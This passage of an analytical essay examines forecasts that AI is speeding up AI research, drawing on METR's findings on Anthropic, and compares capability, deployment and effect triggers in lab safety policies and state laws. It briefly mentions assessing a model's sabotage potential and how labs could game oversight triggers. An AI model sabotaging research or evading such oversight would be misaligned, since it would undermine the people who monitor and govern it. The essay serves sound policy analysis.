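Four years of human progress would take about ten months at 5 times the pace and two months at 25 times. Since the multiplier rises along the way, the simulated time is about four months. The later steps need far more human years but pass just as quickly because the multiplier grows so much. The forecast is extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

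The milestones are defined by capability, but the multiplier applies from the date of each milestone, as though the company had already deployed the AI in its research.

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a model that calculates the speedup from AI's coding and its "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. METR counted 33 parameters in this model and eight in its own. Changing just one of the 33, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

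Lifland and colleagues reached their median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is how they read METR's findings. That factor reflects what Anthropic's staff actually do with AI, so it already includes any delay in adoption up to now. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because in most simulations that reached 1.7 by November, the factor had risen more steeply than that.

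In the median matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. This fits poorly with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic was mainly helping people. The filter may have selected simulations that have the right speed but misrepresent what causes it.

### What each input leaves out

A task share helps explain where a speedup comes from, and a forecaster can ask which tasks AI will take over next. But converting it into a speedup requires weights for the tasks and elasticities between them, and nobody has measured either well. A task share also misses improvements in quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, the bottleneck formula limits the speedup to a factor of two. But if each experiment the AI chooses is worth five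 times as much, progress is at least five times as fast.

A lab can estimate its multiplier from the pace of progress, without weights or elasticities. But the multiplier doesn't show how much the lab will gain from better AI. Suppose coding used to take half of Larkfield's staff time and AI now does it instantly, while at a rival lab AI makes every task twice as fast. Both labs have a labour multiplier of 2. If the next model is 50% faster at everything AI already does, the rival's multiplier rises to 3 and Larkfield's stays at 2, a difference that a forecaster couldn't predict from the current multipliers alone.

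The multiplier also depends on what is assumed about a hypothetical lab without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that lab has the staff it would have had if past hiring trends had continued. If they used current staff instead, a company could raise its multiplier by laying off people whom AI had made redundant, without any change in the AI.

### Two ways to feed in the wrong number

Suppose Larkfield's model could do 90% of research tasks from March, but the lab used AI for only 50% until September. A forecaster who puts f = 0.9 into the equation multiplies labour by 10, when the true figure is 2. Using the labour exponent of 0.55 from Redwood Research's model, the forecaster calculates that algorithmic progress is 3.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, when it is only 1.5 times as fast. Over the six months, the forecaster estimates 21 months' worth of progress, when Larkfield has made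 about nine.

Once the lab catches up, this mistake shifts later dates by at most six months. That hardly matters in a slow takeoff, but in AI 2027's forecast the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes about four months. If the company needed six months to put the coder to work, that step could take up to ten months.

The second mistake is to count a shortage of compute twice. Suppose Larkfield's analysts find that AI makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Their figure already reflects the time researchers spent waiting for chips. A forecaster who mistakes it for a labour multiplier and raises it to the power of 0.55 to account for limited compute gets 1.7. The forecaster would then expect an advance that takes five years without AI to take three years with it, instead of two.

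AI 2027's multipliers invite the same mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland began one estimate with researchers who work 30 times as fast. Such researchers would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, and from informal polls the forecasters guessed that this would cut their productivity to 22%. That leaves a speedup of

30 × 0.22 ≈ 7.

Allowing for more copies, better researchers and less variety among them raised the multiplier to about 25. That figure already accounts for scarce compute, so discounting it for compute again would be double counting. The multiplier does not account for ideas getting harder to find, which the forecast includes separately in its estimate of how many years people would need. A model that uses the multiplier therefore has to include that effect elsewhere.

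### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. AI is the main reason Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast.
2. For that to be true, AI must have made the researchers several times as fast, perhaps ten times.
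3. Better models will speed them up further, by more than enough to make up for harder ideas and scarce compute.
4. The resulting models will outdo people in every field, not only in AI research.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, the pace has just doubled, and it will double again after a certain amount of further progress. How soon superintelligence would arrive depends heavily on how much progress that next doubling requires.

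| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace, in years at the old pace | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 2.4 years |
| The pace never doubles again | 5 years |

Lifland and colleagues assume in one version of their model that AI's effect grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, a rate at which it would double in about a year. Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace, which corresponds to the second row. This is a very rough guide because it rests on two data points from one company and an invented figure of ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates dramatically, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding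 up AI research*, expects the doublings to continue, but argues that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if there are no more doublings after this one.

**Is the speedup of researchers believable?** Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the second premise. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers even seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models, and doubts that its researchers would agree. The median answers in OpenAI's survey were 40% of a team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that these imply frontier AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

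The survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, rather than with no AI, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers twice as fast, the total speedup over no AI would be 2.6 times. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than the survey implies. The 98% is still a useful check on staff who say AI makes them twelve times as fast, because the survey asked what they would give up for AI.

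Harder ideas may cancel out the gains. Cotra's tenfold estimate already allows for the extra help AI must give to sustain the faster pace, but for the pace to double again, that help has to grow even faster. Eth and Davidson's estimate that r is above 1 could support further acceleration, but it describes research that AI does entirely. The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the work, as it is in METR's equation.

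Narayanan's broader doubt is that AI could worsen an existing trend, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. This could happen if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's result partly answers this, because METR measured how good the models were rather than how much the researchers produced. But the result covers about a year, and a shortage of new ideas might take longer to show.

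Tadepalli points out that in Redwood Research's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. If part of Anthropic's speedup came from extra chips, the company would have to raise its spending above the trend again to repeat that part, and new data centres take time to build. The best available evidence against a compute shortage is METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year, although outsiders cannot check it. Eth and Davidson argue that experiments that use less compute could also make up for missing chips.

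Tadepalli finds some evidence against compounding in the recovery of Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting as a leading lab. Its newest models again compete with the best public ones, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided which lab led, Anthropic should now have a clear lead. It may have one in the models that labs keep internal.

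METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, which leaves open whether the gains extend to tasks that are harder to check. Linch replies that AI sped up AI research anyway, while it was still unable to run a medium-sized internet business, and concludes that AI research must be closer to mathematics than to entrepreneurship. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also cites AI's progress in checkable fields, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

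This is a good argument that AI can automate AI research, but it gives little support to the fourth premise. If AI does well at research because research is unusually well defined, its success there is weaker evidence that it will do well at management, diplomacy or other work that is hard to score. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often see collecting data from fields outside AI research as the obstacle. METR did not study that step. Defenders of the premise expect superhuman researchers to find ways to train AI for such fields. Patel thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

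Even people who take the loop seriously still disagree widely. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave it around a 20% chance, and his median for full automation was 2040.

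## Which definition suits a policy trigger

Labs and governments have to decide in advance what they would do if the faster takeoff forecasts are right, even while forecasters disagree. They can do this by setting a trigger, a condition that obliges a lab or government to act once someone judges that it holds. A forecaster who picks a poor definition can revise the forecast later, but a poorly defined trigger may let a lab pass the dangerous point before anyone has to act, or lead a regulator to stop harmless research.

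### What a trigger needs

A good trigger fires early enough for people to act, rests on evidence the enforcer can see, is hard to game, and rarely fires falsely.

Larkfield's model could do the lab's research in March, the lab handed the work over to it in September, and the lab's analysts found the following June that the pace of research had doubled. Suppose that by April of the second year the lab's models would be too capable for its safeguards, and that a regulator needs six months to check the facts and impose restrictions. The regulator would have to start by October of the first year. A capability trigger would leave seven months to spare, and a deployment trigger would leave one. An effect trigger would come two months after the models had become too capable for the safeguards.

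This ranking can reverse. If coding agents double the pace of research while people still choose every idea, a capability trigger set at full replacement of the staff fires last. A trigger set at partial replacement would solve that problem, but it would also fire at labs where little has changed.

| | Capability | Deployment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Usually the earliest, unless set at full replacement | Usually in time, with less to spare | Late, unless expected speedups count |
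| Visible to the enforcer | Only with access to unreleased models | Yes, with access to the lab's records | Only with internal scores and dates |
| Hard to game | No: the lab can test half-heartedly | Fairly, if the enforcer compares several records | Fairly, though the choice of baseline matters a lot |
| Seldom fires falsely | No: tests are cleaner than real research | Fairly, though a lab can deploy a useless system | Fairly, though hiring and luck also speed up research |

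None of the three definitions does well on every criterion. Deployment has the fewest weaknesses, mainly because an auditor can trace whether a person or an AI did a task, but a lab can hand over a lot of work to AI without its research getting faster or more dangerous. Capability may be becoming less suitable as a trigger, because Kinniment and colleagues found that the skills AI research needs are getting harder to measure.

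False alarms also add up over repeated tests. If a test wrongly fires for one harmless model in twenty, and a lab tests ten models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. How much this matters depends on what the trigger sets off. Let p be the probability that research really is about to speed up dangerously, C the cost of acting needlessly, and H the harm avoided by acting when it is. Acting is worthwhile if

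p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is 50, a 2% probability is enough to justify an outside review that costs 1, while a pause that costs 20 requires a probability of about 29%. A trigger for a review can therefore be much more sensitive than a trigger for a pause.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has contained a threshold for AI research since October 2024. In March 2025 the company split that threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling.

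The lower level was a capability threshold, and it became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that less would depend on that determination.

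Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher as the benchmark. A model now met the threshold if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. This was still a capability definition, because it concerned what a model could do, but it now set the threshold by the size of an effect, the speed-up in AI progress.

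Readers noticed that the wording could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. The two are far apart. With a labour exponent of 0.55 and algorithms supplying 60% of progress, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Anthropic chose the more demanding meaning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, gives two ways to meet the threshold:

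- **Replacement:** the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** the company observes or expects twice the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause, such that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

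Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the replacement route and makes the acceleration route harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Greater acceleration must seem "likely" if the trend continues, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic made the change because of a case that came up in discussion, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. It decided that this case should not count because slowdowns from other causes might keep cancelling out AI's help.

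In index points a year, the acceleration route now works like this at Larkfield, assuming that AI is the main cause and the trend is likely to continue:

| Pace without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Pace with AI | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 14 | Met | Not met |
| 14 | 20 | 28 | Met | Not met |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | Met | Met |

The first row is the case Anthropic had in mind. The reasoning is sound if the only worry is runaway acceleration. But a lab in that position depends on AI for half its progress, and its staff may understand much less of the research than they used to. The replacement route would not cover such a lab until AI could do the research without the staff.

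Anthropic used three wordings of its threshold in less than five months, though each revision has a reasonable explanation. The last took effect one week before the assessment date in the company's August risk report. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. A company that can redefine its threshold when it gets close will have trouble persuading outsiders that the threshold is binding. Anthropic acknowledges that the onset of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

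Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The main procedural consequence is that at least one outside organisation must review the full risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, and redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security good enough to keep models from well-resourced thieves, but says it cannot commit to them on its own.

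### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if either of two indicators is met. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

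"Critical" combines capability and effect, like Anthropic's threshold, but its effect test is much stricter. Suppose a generation took Larkfield 20 weeks in 2024. Doubling the pace would cut that to ten weeks, which would satisfy the arithmetic of Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's requires four weeks. "High" is easier to reach but harder to verify, because it compares a model's impact with that of an imaginary assistant. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these levels may change.

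The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. The first is AI that Google has used to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. This definition combines deployment and effect, and it contains no number, so Google has a lot of room to decide what "substantially" means. The second is AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is easier to meet than Anthropic's replacement route in that it concerns a team rather than the entire research staff, but it allows less extra cost.

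A government that wanted to apply one rule to all three companies could not simply adopt their thresholds. If research doubled in pace, one company might have to act, a second might still be far below its highest level, and whether the third had reached its threshold might be open to interpretation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR further objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation.

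METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more use of leading indicators. The criticism about acceleration matters most for designing a trigger, because a lab that looks only for AI that can replace its researchers may miss when AI makes those researchers several times as fast.

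The next risk report appeared in mid-August. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that AI was making its research significantly faster. The public report qualified this with "but not yet by a factor of 2".

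Anthropic had been less definite in the private version, where it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from that version and, Brinsa reports, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, even though the public statement was accurate. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in both directions were equally likely, the chance of a speedup above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but readers of the public version had no way to know that the estimate was close to 2.

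In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible, because an early warning has to come before the risk is high to be useful.

In a share-sale filing the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

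Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's numbers don't settle the matter. METR's main analysis of the index put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one. The policy requires a doubling against two baselines, and on each there is a reason to think the ratio is lower:

- **The pace without AI:** METR's guess at AI's part in the speedup puts today's pace at only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI.
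- **The fastest earlier pace:** METR compared the new pace with an average over nineteen months that included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, the ratio is again about 1.6.

However, most of METR's team thought a doubling likely after seeing evidence unavailable to outsiders. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so a lab at 1.9 could meet the threshold if its next models looked even better. Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic stated in a further filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations and its overall rate of progress.

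The word "expect" therefore let the company declare the threshold met without waiting for a proven doubling, as an early trigger requires. But it also made the date depend on the company's private forecasts, and a company that preferred to wait could probably have justified waiting.

It is also unclear which duties the declaration triggered. The acceleration route concerns the pace of a company's research, while the duty to get an outside review concerns a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic did not consider its newest model to have crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company can meet the threshold without having any one "highly capable" model for a reviewer to examine. A trigger based on effect should attach its duties to the lab, because the faster pace may be due to many models, tools and habits together.

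### Who can see the evidence

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| At least 200 Anthropic employees | The full risk report |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | Nearly the full report, with answers to some questions |
| The public | A redacted version, and whatever the reviewers may publish |

Under Anthropic's policy, formal reviewers have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism freely as long as they keep its secrets. They also judge whether the redactions were justified. The terms have varied in practice. Anthropic had the right to veto material in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings,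 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. If so, publishing them might hasten what the trigger is meant to control. This argument applies only to public disclosure, since an official bound by confidentiality could see the same evidence without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

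Confidential reporting would be more routine, and some state laws already require it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, and the public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must report serious incidents to the office within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

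New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish a framework, and they have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Delaney and colleagues explain in their guide to internal-use reports that developers are expected to manage and report risks from internal use under the New York law, as they are under California's. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

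California's law does not treat a doubled pace of research as a reportable incident. An official learns of it only if the developer's own assessment connects it to a catastrophic risk and the summary mentions it. The audits in Illinois could help because they would let an outsider compare a lab's conduct with its framework, but an annual audit is slow for this purpose. If a lab's pace doubled the day after one audit, the lab would make two years' worth of progress at the old pace before the next.

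Company reports have gaps too. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may cover models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model that staff began to use the day after that date could go unmentioned in these reports for about seven months. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline starts only at that determination. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand an outside review. It had not done so at the time of the August report, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* urged it to do so next time.

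### Proposals to slow research down

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*). Several later proposals give more detail on what would trigger a slowdown. They all must define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises about regulation.

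The Institute for Progress, a think tank that published Fist and colleagues' work, favours if-then thresholds, in which a government commits in advance to a particular response if a measured condition is met. The advantage is that officials settle the response before a crisis, when no company yet knows whether it will cross the threshold. The difficulty is defining the condition. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a careful definition may need several corrections within months, and most legislatures amend laws much more slowly than that. A law could instead name the kinds of evidence to be used and let an agency set and revise the numbers.

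Amodei's proposed legislation includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A capability triggers the wait, and the wait restricts deployment, so nobody has to prove that research has sped up. The lab also loses more progress by waiting when the danger is greater. In a 90-day wait, it loses 18 days of progress if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 90 days if it would double the pace.

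The weak point is the phrase "much stronger". If the wait applied to any model that improves on the last one by 10 index points, Larkfield could put five models to work, each 5 points better than the one before, and gain 25 points without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a wait would close this loophole. Ninety days is also too short to learn whether the previous model had doubled the pace, since that would take about five months on the Larkfield figures. But evaluators could use the time to test the new model itself, which is the purpose of Amodei's accompanying demands for outside testing and evaluators inside labs.

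David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. A fixed wait would be easier for a leading company to bear. But it would apply only to frontier models, and a smaller company more than three months behind would lose little.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The yardstick suggested by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the model's average error per token, in natural logarithms, then

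perplexity = e^L.

An error of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive for a trigger because it is a single number every lab already tracks, and because it improves smoothly instead of reaching a maximum as benchmark scores do.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious. Suppose Larkfield's model is exactly at the limit. The lab can still train it on research tasks for months, after which the model runs experiments far better but predicts ordinary text no better than before.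 The limit would then restrict pretraining but not the kind of training that does most to automate research. Perplexity might serve as one of several measures, but it is a poor trigger on its own.

### A trigger in stages

Since each definition fails on a different criterion, a regulator could use all three and attach different duties to each. After its March test results, Larkfield might have to inform the regulator in confidence and let outsiders test the model. Once it handed over its experiments in September, it might have to admit resident evaluators and prove that its staff still catch planted faults. If there were signs that its pace had doubled, it might have to wait before using each new model in the research. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or easier thresholds, with milder duties, may be sensible.

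A policy trigger with separate stages for capability, deployment and effect can match its measures to the strength of the evidence. Early evidence is weak, so it should trigger only measures that impose little burden, while stronger evidence can justify heavier ones. If each stage works independently, the trigger can also handle events that happen in an unexpected order. For example, if the pace of progress doubles while AI is still only assisting people, the measures tied to effect begin even if the other two stages haven't been reached.

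A regulator could also combine the three signs into one decision. Suppose that each sign appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, and that the signs' errors are independent.

| The trigger fires if | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign appears | 1% | 27% |
| At least two appear | 10% | 3% |
| All three appear | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three signs (capability, deployment and effect) would miss about half the dangerous cases. Instead, any one sign could trigger a review, and any two could trigger a pause. Real errors would not be fully independent, because a lab that tests its models half-heartedly may also keep poor records, so the true figures would be worse.

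Stages face serious objections. They create more definitions to dispute, and a lab could spend months arguing about which stage it has reached. The first stages may also be permanently triggered. Anthropic and OpenAI already delegate a lot of research work to agents, so both would meet a low deployment threshold from its first day, and the threshold would distinguish nothing. And if progress accelerates sharply, a lab could pass through all the stages before a regulator can respond to the first.

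The last objection is the hardest to meet, but it is stronger against a trigger that relies on effect alone, because that trigger would fire only after most of that acceleration had happened. It is mainly a reason to impose the burdensome duties earlier. A wait could begin when a lab has both a model that passes the capability tests and records showing that the model does the research, without proof that the pace has increased. Measurements of the pace would then be used to decide whether to lengthen the wait or lift it. A lab that wanted the wait lifted would have to show its evidence, so it would have less reason to redact the evidence.
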